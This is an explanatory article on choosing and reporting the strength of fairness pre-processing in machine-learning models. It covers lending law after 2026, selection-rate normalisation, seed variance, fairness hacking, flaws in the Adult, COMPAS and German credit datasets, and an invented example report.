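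The upper limit on the smallest possible gap is more secure than the lower limit. Whatever accuracy and gap a trained model has, a trade-off at least that good must be possible, even if the model is far from the best. The lower limit needs an estimate of how much better another model could be. To get one, Taufiq and colleagues train two more networks separately and move the limit down if either beats the original curve. They had to do so for only two of 12 curves, but training two networks can't rule out that a much better one exists.

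The approach was tested on Adult, COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and the Jigsaw text collection. About 45% of the results from adversarial training were worse than the upper limit, so better models almost certainly existed. The share was only 3% for a method that smooths the estimated distribution of predictions. The intervals can also prevent false alarms. In one COMPAS example, the same model produced visibly different curves on two random test sets, which might have suggested that one came from a worse method, but both curves were inside the interval.

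Taufiq and colleagues call results inside these intervals "permissible", which means only that the data can't show them to be worse than necessary. A permissible gap could still be illegal or unjust. The guarantee also applies to one accuracy level at a time, so a developer who compares many levels and picks the most attractive interval can't rely on the full 95%.

### Why published settings seldom transfer

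Choosing a strength takes a lot of data and computing time, but a strength copied from a paper can miss the fairness target when used on different data. Suppose a paper recommends random repair with λ between 0.2 and 0.3, and two lenders want a selection ratio of 0.8. Each has two groups of equal size, A and B, and its model selects fully repaired records at the average of the two groups' rates. Without repair, the first lender approves 60% of A and 45% of B, and it reaches its target at λ = 0.22. The second approves 20% of A and 10% of B, and it needs λ = 0.67. At λ = 0.3, its ratio is 0.62.

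The best setting can vary just as much on a single dataset. For a logistic regression on Adult, González Zelaya found a best d of 0.18 with preferential sampling, which copies and drops the records closest to the decision boundary. With SMOTE, which creates artificial records similar to real ones, the best d was −0.82. The best d also varied by model. With preferential sampling, it was −0.18 for a decision tree and −1.15 for naive Bayes, and −1.15 is outside the range the method was originally meant to cover.

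The appropriate strength also depends on the fairness measure. On Adult, COMPAS and German credit, equal selection rates required a stronger correction than equal true positive rates. A published setting chosen to equalize selection rates would therefore be stronger than necessary for a lender that wants equal true positive rates.

The shape of the trade-off also differs between datasets. Taufiq and colleagues found that getting the parity gap close to zero was much easier on Jigsaw than on COMPAS. On Adult and COMPAS, the gap grew gradually as accuracy rose, but on CelebA it grew sharply once accuracy passed 90%. They argue against using the same fairness threshold for every dataset, since a threshold that barely reduces accuracy on one can reduce it a lot on another. This is a good argument about accuracy, but it doesn't follow that people in the second dataset deserve less protection.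 A published range is most useful for deciding where to add points in a new sweep.

The distortion limit of Calmon and colleagues is even harder to copy, because it depends on the developer's own scores for each kind of change and can't be tuned with data. Their method's other main limit, ε, caps the relative difference between groups in the rate of each outcome. A developer can derive ε from a fairness floor. For example, ε = 0.25 guarantees a selection ratio of at least 0.8 in the altered data.

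For COMPAS, Calmon and colleagues scored moving someone into the next age group as 1 and changing the seriousness of the charge as 2. Moving someone by two age groups scored 10,000, which effectively ruled it out. They chose these numbers for demonstration, judged them reasonable, and leave practitioners to adjust them. With an average distortion limit of 0.25, no solution existed once ε fell to about 0.2, and the original data already qualified above 0.59, which narrows the choice of ε but doesn't show which value is right.

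The distortion limit exists to protect individuals from large changes to their records. With a limit of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, pre-processing lowered the recorded reoffending rate of African-American men from 59.3% to 40.4% and left the rates for women the same. A developer can't tell from test data whether that is too much rewriting. A sweep could measure accuracy at each limit, but picking the most accurate one would turn the limit into another strength parameter and give up the protection.

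### Lenders' searches for less discriminatory models

US lenders have had a legal reason to run this kind of search. Under the interpretation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that regulators used until 2026, a lender could justify a practice that harmed one group more than others by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory practice could reasonably meet that need equally well. For a credit model, this works like an accuracy budget. The lender looks for models that predict default about as well as its current one, and chooses the one with the smallest gap between groups. It can vary the strength of pre-processing, the columns, the model's settings or the random seed.

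It is hard to decide how much accuracy a model can lose and still do "as well". In the invented sweep, a lender that allows no loss of accuracy would stay at λ = 0. One that ignores differences of less than one standard error (1.6 points) would choose λ = 0.5, and one that ignores differences of less than two would choose λ = 0.75. But a limit based on standard errors shrinks as the test set grows. With 50,000 test records and the same results, two standard errors would be about 0.3 points, and the lender would stop at λ = 0.25. A large bank, with more test records, would then have to do less for fairness than a small one. A fixed limit, based on what the lender's mistakes cost, avoids this.

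The lender also needs to know when it has searched enough, since it can always train another model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes a stopping rule for searches that retrain a model repeatedly. The rule estimates an upper limit on the gains from further retraining. A lender could show this estimate to a court as evidence of a serious effort.

Lenders outside the mortgage market generally aren't allowed to ask applicants about their race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates distort the measured gap, and a larger test set doesn't remove the distortion.

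The legal reason for these searches became much weaker in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April rule removed the "effects test" that had been in its lending regulation since 1977 (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

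On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the rule in federal court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, after the one in May. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether judges will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

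Lenders that face claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law still have a reason to search. But if courts accept the Justice Department's view of race-neutral steps, a lender that chooses λ to raise one group's approval rate may also have to defend that choice. The April rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders had used to lend to groups that faced documented disparities.

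## Reporting the trade-off honestly across datasets

A lender that has to defend its choice of λ will usually cite the model's accuracy and its parity gap. Both numbers can be correct and still mislead, because they also depend on how many people the model selects and which people the lender tested it on, and because the lender may have left out other results.

### Selection rates

In the earlier example, two groups have average credit scores of 60 and 50, with a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 55, the lender approves 69% of one group and 31% of the other, a gap of 38 points. If it raises the cut-off to 75, it approves 6.7% and 0.6%. The gap shrinks to 6 points although nobody's score has changed, but the selection ratio falls from 0.45 to 0.09.

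Žliobaitė demonstrated this effect on Adult by training a logistic regression and varying only its threshold. At both extremes, where the model accepts everyone or nobody, the parity gap vanished and accuracy moved towards that of random decisions. Žliobaitė therefore recommends normalising both accuracy and the parity gap when models accept different shares of people.

Normalised accuracy is a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa:

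κ = (A − R) / (1 − R), where R = π₀π + (1 − π₀)(1 − π).

A is the model's accuracy, π is the share of people it selects, and π₀ is the share with positive labels. R is the accuracy of selecting the same share at random, so κ is 0 for random decisions and 1 for perfect ones.

The normalised gap is the parity gap divided by the largest gap possible at that selection rate. The gap is largest when the model selects everyone in the advantaged group before anyone in the other:

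largest gap = min(π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α)),

where α is the advantaged group's share of the population. The table gives both kinds of measure for models that don't use sex as an input.

| Adult | Selected | Accuracy | Parity gap | κ | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 24.7% | 100% | 19.9 points | 1.00 | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 84.9% | 17.6 points | 0.57 | 60% |
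| Logistic regression, massaged | 22.1% | 83.5% | 6.9 points | 0.54 | 21% |
| Naive Bayes | 14.4% | 81.4% | 10.9 points | 0.42 | 51% |
| Naive Bayes, massaged | 15.4% | 81.5% | 6.8 points | 0.43 | 30% |

Massaging the logistic regression's training labels still looks worthwhile after normalising, since the gap falls by almost two thirds and κ falls only slightly. Normalising changes other comparisons more. The ordinary logistic regression looks slightly fairer than its training labels by the raw gap, but its normalised gap is larger. The two massaged models have almost the same raw gap, but the naive Bayes model selects fewer people, and its normalised gap is 9 points larger.

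Normalising doesn't remove every effect of the threshold. On Adult, the normalised gap stayed roughly constant over a wide range of selection rates, but in the credit score example it rises from 38% to 83% when the lender raises the cut-off. Publishing each group's size and selection rate is safest, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them. If the number of loans or jobs is fixed, the developer can compare all models at the selection rate this implies, and the raw measures are enough.

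### Splits and seeds

Repeating an experiment with a different random split of the data may give a different curve. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) looked for avoidable causes of this variation in the code of an earlier comparison by Friedler and colleagues. That code tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary models at their default settings, and it chose settings by their results on the test data.

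Schelter and colleagues then tested feature repair at levels 0.5 and 1.0, reweighing and two post-processing methods on the German credit dataset. They used logistic regressions and decision trees, both tuned and untuned, and did 1,344 runs with 16 random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. In many cases, tuning made the models more accurate and their fairness less variable from seed to seed. A report should therefore state how much tuning the baseline received, since a poorly tuned baseline makes any correction look better. Tuning couldn't remove all the variation, because each test set had only 200 people.

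They also warn against dropping incomplete records without saying so. In the Adult dataset, the country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people, and 14% of people with incomplete records have high incomes, compared with 24% of people with complete records. In their tests, filling in the missing values hardly affected the selection ratio. The models were more accurate on the incomplete records than on the complete ones, probably because low incomes are easier to predict.

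Training is also random, which is another reason to repeat it at every setting, including the baseline. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that the order in which a neural network receives its training records explains most of the variation in fairness between runs, because the network's predictions are less certain for groups with few records. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), individual models trained on COMPAS had radically different error rates for each group. Combining many models left a gap in false positive rates of 1.8 to 3 points, much smaller than other papers often report.

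Intervals can show which settings can be distinguished with the available data. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) studied an in-processing method whose setting, r, limits how much of a model's explanatory power may come from race, sex and age. With 20,800 law students, the intervals for the model's coefficients were narrow enough to separate neighbouring values of r. With 5,855 COMPAS defendants, the intervals at r = 0.2 and r = 0.5 overlapped, even though the estimates were far apart. A smooth curve through the COMPAS estimates would make them look more precise than they are.

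Panero and colleagues get such intervals by resampling the data many times and refitting the model each time. With pre-processing, the developer should also repeat the repair or reweighing in every resample, because the ranks and weights are estimates too. The developer should also keep all copies of a person's record on the same side of the train-test split.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports results from five seeds compactly. For each seed, it calculates an interval for the change in the parity gap on the same test documents, then counts how many intervals include zero. For documents about one legal article, all five intervals included zero when keywords determined which documents belonged to the protected ethnic group, but only three did when software that recognises names determined this. The number of protected documents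 also fell from 136 to 59, so readers need to know how the researchers defined the group as well as how many seeds they used. With so few documents, an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that nothing changed.

### Choosing what to report after seeing the results

A developer who has run a sweep can also choose which fairness measure, groups and test population to report. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to abuse this freedom. The developer can keep the measure fixed and search through protected attributes until the result looks fair, or keep the attribute fixed and search through measures.

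They tried both on a US survey of medical spending, using a logistic regression that predicts how much care people use. For race, four of 12 measures indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. The survey also has 134 attributes with two values each, so some will show a gap by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted 5% error rate by 134. The racial gap in true positive rates was 12.1 points, with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. The corrected interval was −9.3 to 33.4, which includes zero. The parity gap of 8.4 points remained significant, with a corrected interval from 2.2 to 14.6.

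This correction protects against false alarms, but a company could abuse it to hide a real gap. If the company tests race together with 133 irrelevant attributes, the correction may widen the interval for race enough to include zero. Meding and Hagendorff also advise choosing the protected attributes and the measure before the analysis and justifying the choice, which guards against this abuse. They suggest that researchers register their plans in advance and label any later searches as exploratory.

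Results can change even if the fairness measure and the protected attribute stay the same. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained one model for every combination of nine design choices, 61,440 in total, to predict who has public health insurance in the United States. They then scored each model in 28 ways, varying whether they compared the largest racial group with everyone else or all racial groups separately, whether they included small groups, and which of seven test populations they used, such as only people in Los Angeles or only US citizens.

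The fairness measure was the equalised odds gap, which runs from 0 (best) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the highest of the 28 scores exceeded the lowest by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.64 with the main evaluation and 0 with another.

Some of this wide range is probably noise from tiny groups. When there are more than two groups, the measure is the largest difference between any pair, which grows with the number of groups even if a model treats them all alike. Suppose 250 people each have a 40% chance of selection. The gap will average about 5 points if they form two groups of 125, but the largest gap will average about 30 points if they form ten groups of 25. Merging the small groups would reduce this noise, but it can also hide real mistreatment of one of them.

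Simson and colleagues call their approach a multiverse analysis. Researchers list the reasonable choices, run all the combinations and publish the whole distribution of results. This can take less computation than it sounds, because a random 1% of the models was enough to identify the most important design choices, which were how the researchers divided the data into training and test sets and where they set the cut-off. For a sweep of λ, a developer could show the curve under each reasonable definition of the groups and say which was the main analysis.

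The share of tests that fail also depends on the chosen threshold. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, re-examined tests in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified white and Black men. The selection ratio was below 0.8 in 55% of the tests, but below 0.666 in only 21%. A ratio of 0.666 is about the level at which a difference becomes statistically significant in lists of that length. A developer who reports the share of tests that fail should therefore also show the distribution of ratios.

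### Averages over datasets that disagree

In the sweep by Feldman and colleagues, full repair lowered balanced accuracy by about 2 points on Adult and 22 on German credit. The unweighted average loss is 12 points, which is far from the loss on either dataset. Weighting each dataset by its number of people gives an average of 2.4 points, which almost hides the large loss on German credit.

Averaging signed gaps is worse, because a 10-point gap in favour of men on one dataset cancels a 10-point gap in favour of women on another. Averaging the sizes of the gaps avoids this but hides the overshoot. Ganesh and colleagues point out that the benchmark that ranked HSIC first averaged results from mostly large datasets, which concealed the method's weakness on small ones.

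The same problem can occur within one dataset. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict income in each US state and applied the same three corrections in every state. The one pre-processing method, learned fair representations, reduced the parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. A post-processing method that equalised selection rates lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

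The size of the region also mattered. Applying learned fair representations once to the whole country reduced the gap between white and Black people from 17.7 to 16.6 percentage points and accuracy from 81.7% to 78.7%. Applying them separately in each state reduced the combined gap from 16.9 to 14.0 points and accuracy from 82.8% to 79.4%. A result for the United States is therefore incomplete unless researchers report whether they fitted the correction nationally or by state. Models also behaved unpredictably when Ding and colleagues trained them in one state and tested them in another, so a lender that expands into a new state can't assume that its existing trade-off curve still applies.

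### Faults in the usual datasets

Readers may learn little about lending or criminal justice from even perfectly reported results if the data are unsuitable. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed more than 500 articles and found that the most popular dataset was Adult, with 118 uses, followed by COMPAS with 81 and German credit with 35. They conclude that all three are poor general-purpose tests of fairness.

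Adult's main fault is its income threshold of $50,000. Ding and colleagues traced the data to a 1994 census survey and rebuilt it with exact incomes. The median income was $26,000, and 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women had incomes below the threshold. A model can therefore be right about most women by always predicting a low income. An ordinary logistic regression was right about 92.7% of women but only 85% of people overall, whereas models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups.

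Ding and colleagues then repeated their experiments with thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. Achieving parity lowered accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The small losses that many researchers report on Adult may therefore be partly due to its $50,000 threshold. The results for learned fair representations are harder to interpret, because they tuned that method at $50,000 and kept the same settings for the other thresholds.

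As a replacement, they built a collection of prediction tasks from newer census surveys, covering every state from 2014 to 2018. The income task includes 1.66 million people in 2018, so sampling error is tiny. But the standard version keeps the $50,000 threshold, which creates a different prediction task in each state. After the standard filtering, the median income in 2015 was $36,000 in California and $45,000 in Connecticut. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) points out that researchers also need to report which records they filtered out and which threshold they used.

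The trade-off can also be misleading when a task has almost no accuracy to lose. In one of the new tasks, the model predicts whether a young adult has stayed at the same address for a year. Giving everyone the same answer is right 73.6% of the time, and logistic regression is right 73.7% of the time. A sweep on this task would show that even full repair barely affects accuracy, because the original model had learned almost nothing. Reporting the accuracy of a constant answer, which is the end point of Fairea's baseline, makes this obvious.

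The labels in COMPAS record whether police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, equally law-abiding groups can have different rearrest rates, which biases the labels in both the training and the test data. The data also contain clerical errors.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found another mistake in ProPublica's two-year file. Among people it couldn't follow for a full two years, ProPublica kept those who had reoffended and dropped those who hadn't, which makes reoffending look more common than it was. Two papers that correct this mistake differently will have different baselines before either applies a fairness method.

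*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) handles these objections well. It uses COMPAS only for a technical comparison with an earlier method on the same data, and warns that the data contain no reliable ground truth.

The German credit dataset is small and old, with records from 1973 to 1975. The bank had already approved everyone in it, and its creators included extra bad loans to make the outcomes more balanced. The model's "approval rate" is therefore not the rate the bank would see among real applicants.

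Sex also can't be recovered from the German credit data, because one column combines it with marital status and uses the same code for single men and for women who are or have been married. This wasn't apparent from the original documentation, which listed the codes incorrectly. A corrected version appeared in 2019. Schelter and colleagues used sex as the protected attribute in their experiment that year, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still uses that column to divide borrowers into men and women. Accuracy figures from such studies may be sound, but the reported gaps between "men" and "women" are differences between two mixed groups. Researchers can instead use age, which has its own column.

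### What group averages hide

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups and approves 60 white men, 60 Black women, 40 white women and 40 Black men. It approves half of the applicants of each sex and half of those of each race. The parity gaps for sex and race are therefore both zero, but approval rates differ by up to 20 points between subgroups.

A report can show this by listing the selection rate for each combination of protected attributes and the number of people in each. These groups are often very small. In the COMPAS data that Panero and colleagues used, the smallest combinations of race and sex contain two people, so the only possible selection rates are 0%, 50% and 100%. Writing "too few to estimate" is more honest than printing such a rate or dropping the group without comment.

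The parity gap also doesn't show who gained and who lost. The table uses Žliobaitė's figures for Adult to compare three ways a perfect model could reach parity.

| Correction | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Select more women | 31.2% | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Select fewer men | 11.3% | 11.3% | 86.6% |
| Do both, with the same total | 24.7% | 24.7% | 91.3% |

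Selecting fewer men closes the gap without helping any woman. Philosophers call this levelling down. The strongest label switching in the face-recognition experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues came close to it. Massaging did much better on Adult, where Žliobaitė's figures imply that the logistic regression's selection rate for women rose from about 8% to 17%, while the rate for men fell only from about 26% to 24%.

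A correction can lower the advantaged group's rate without levelling down. The drop is unavoidable if the bank can make only a fixed number of loans, and it fixes a mistake if loan officers had approved unqualified friends in group A. Readers can judge whether a drop is levelling down only if they see each group's results before and after the correction. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends that audits of updated models list each group's true and false positive rates under the old and new versions, as well as the changes. It also warns that separate 95% intervals for several rates don't give 95% confidence in all of them at once.

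### How well researchers follow the advice

Recent audits suggest that most papers fall well short of these standards. Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of results from studies of fairness in hiring software. Of these, 21 (75%) included only single estimates, with no interval or other measure of variation, and only four included such a measure for every result. They propose a standard report card that covers how severe an unfair outcome would be, how likely it is, and how strong the evidence is.

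Medical researchers have more detailed reporting guidelines, but their reporting is often still incomplete. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that interprets pregnancy scans. The median study followed 64% of TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting prediction models. Only 11 studies compared results between groups of mothers, and none had set a fairness threshold in advance.

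Some conferences require a checklist, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) reproduces the conference's instructions, under which answering "No" is generally not grounds for rejection. Researchers therefore have to disclose that information is missing, but they don't have to supply it to meet the checklist requirement.

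### A model report

In this invented example, developers test one repair method on three datasets. The loan data have 10,000 test records, split equally between groups A and B. The hiring data have 2,000, of which 600 are from B, and the credit data have 200, of which 60 are from B. The method keeps every column, so λ = 0 leaves the data unchanged and serves as the baseline. A positive gap favours A.

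| Dataset | λ | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | A selected | B selected | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0 | 80.0% | 80.1% | 62% | 42% | 20 (17.5 to 22.5) |
| Loans | 0.25 | 79.9% | 80.0% | 60% | 44% | 16 (13.5 to 18.5) |
| Loans | 0.5 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 58% | 47% | 11 (8.5 to 13.5) |
| Loans | 0.75 | 79.0% | 79.0% | 56% | 50% | 6 (3.5 to 8.5) |
| Loans | 1 | 78.0% | 77.9% | 54% | 53% | 1 (−1.5 to 3.5) |
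| Hiring | 0 | 84.0% | 79.5% | 30% | 18% | 12 (7 to 17) |
| Hiring | 0.25 | 84.1% | 79.5% | 29% | 20% | 9 (4 to 14) |
| Hiring | 0.5 | 84.2% | 79.6% | 28% | 22% | 6 (1 to 11) |
| Hiring | 0.75 | 83.8% | 79.2% | 27% | 25% | 2 (−3 to 7) |
| Hiring | 1 | 83.0% | 78.0% | 25% | 29% | −4 (−9 to 1) |
| Small credit file | 0 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 82% | 68% | 14 (−1 to 29) |
| Small credit file | 0.25 | 74.0% | 65.7% | 80% | 70% | 10 (−5 to 25) |
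| Small credit file | 0.5 | 72.5% | 61.3% | 85% | 77% | 8 (−6 to 22) |
| Small credit file | 0.75 | 71.0% | 55.0% | 93% | 90% | 3 (−7 to 13) |
| Small credit file | 1 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 (everyone approved) |

Before training any models, the developers decided to use the weakest repair that met two conditions on separate validation data: a gap of at most 7 points, and a balanced accuracy no more than 2 points below the baseline. They chose λ = 0.75 for loans and λ = 0.5 for hiring. No setting met both conditions on the small credit file, so they report a failure there and recommend no repair. They used the test data only after making these choices. They calculated the intervals by resampling the people and repeating the repair and training each time with a new seed.

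At the chosen setting for loans, the model approves 400 more people in B and 300 fewer in A than the baseline. The hiring model selects 24 more in B and 28 fewer in A. The interval for the hiring gap extends to 11 points, so the true gap may be above the 7-point limit. However, both hiring models scored the same people, and the interval for the reduction in the gap runs from 2 to 10 points, which is good evidence that the repair narrowed the gap.

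On the small credit file, accuracy falls only from 75% to 70%, but balanced accuracy falls to 50% because the fully repaired model approves everyone. Even before repair, the gap could be zero, so the file is too small to show whether the model needed correcting. The developers don't average the results across datasets. At full repair, the average gap would be −1 point, close to perfect parity, even though the individual results are one success, one possible overshoot and one useless model.

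They also list results for men and women within each group. The hiring test data include only 90 women in group B, and the interval for their 19% selection rate runs from 12% to 28%.

Finally, the developers explain their doubts about the labels. The loan data include only people who received a loan, so the results may not apply to applicants whom the bank used to refuse. In the hiring data, the labels are managers' ratings. Two reviewers who didn't know the applicants' groups re-rated 100 people in B whom managers had rated poorly, and disagreed with the managers about 12 of them. The reviewers didn't re-rate anyone in A, so the developers can't tell whether the managers were harsher towards B or simply inconsistent.
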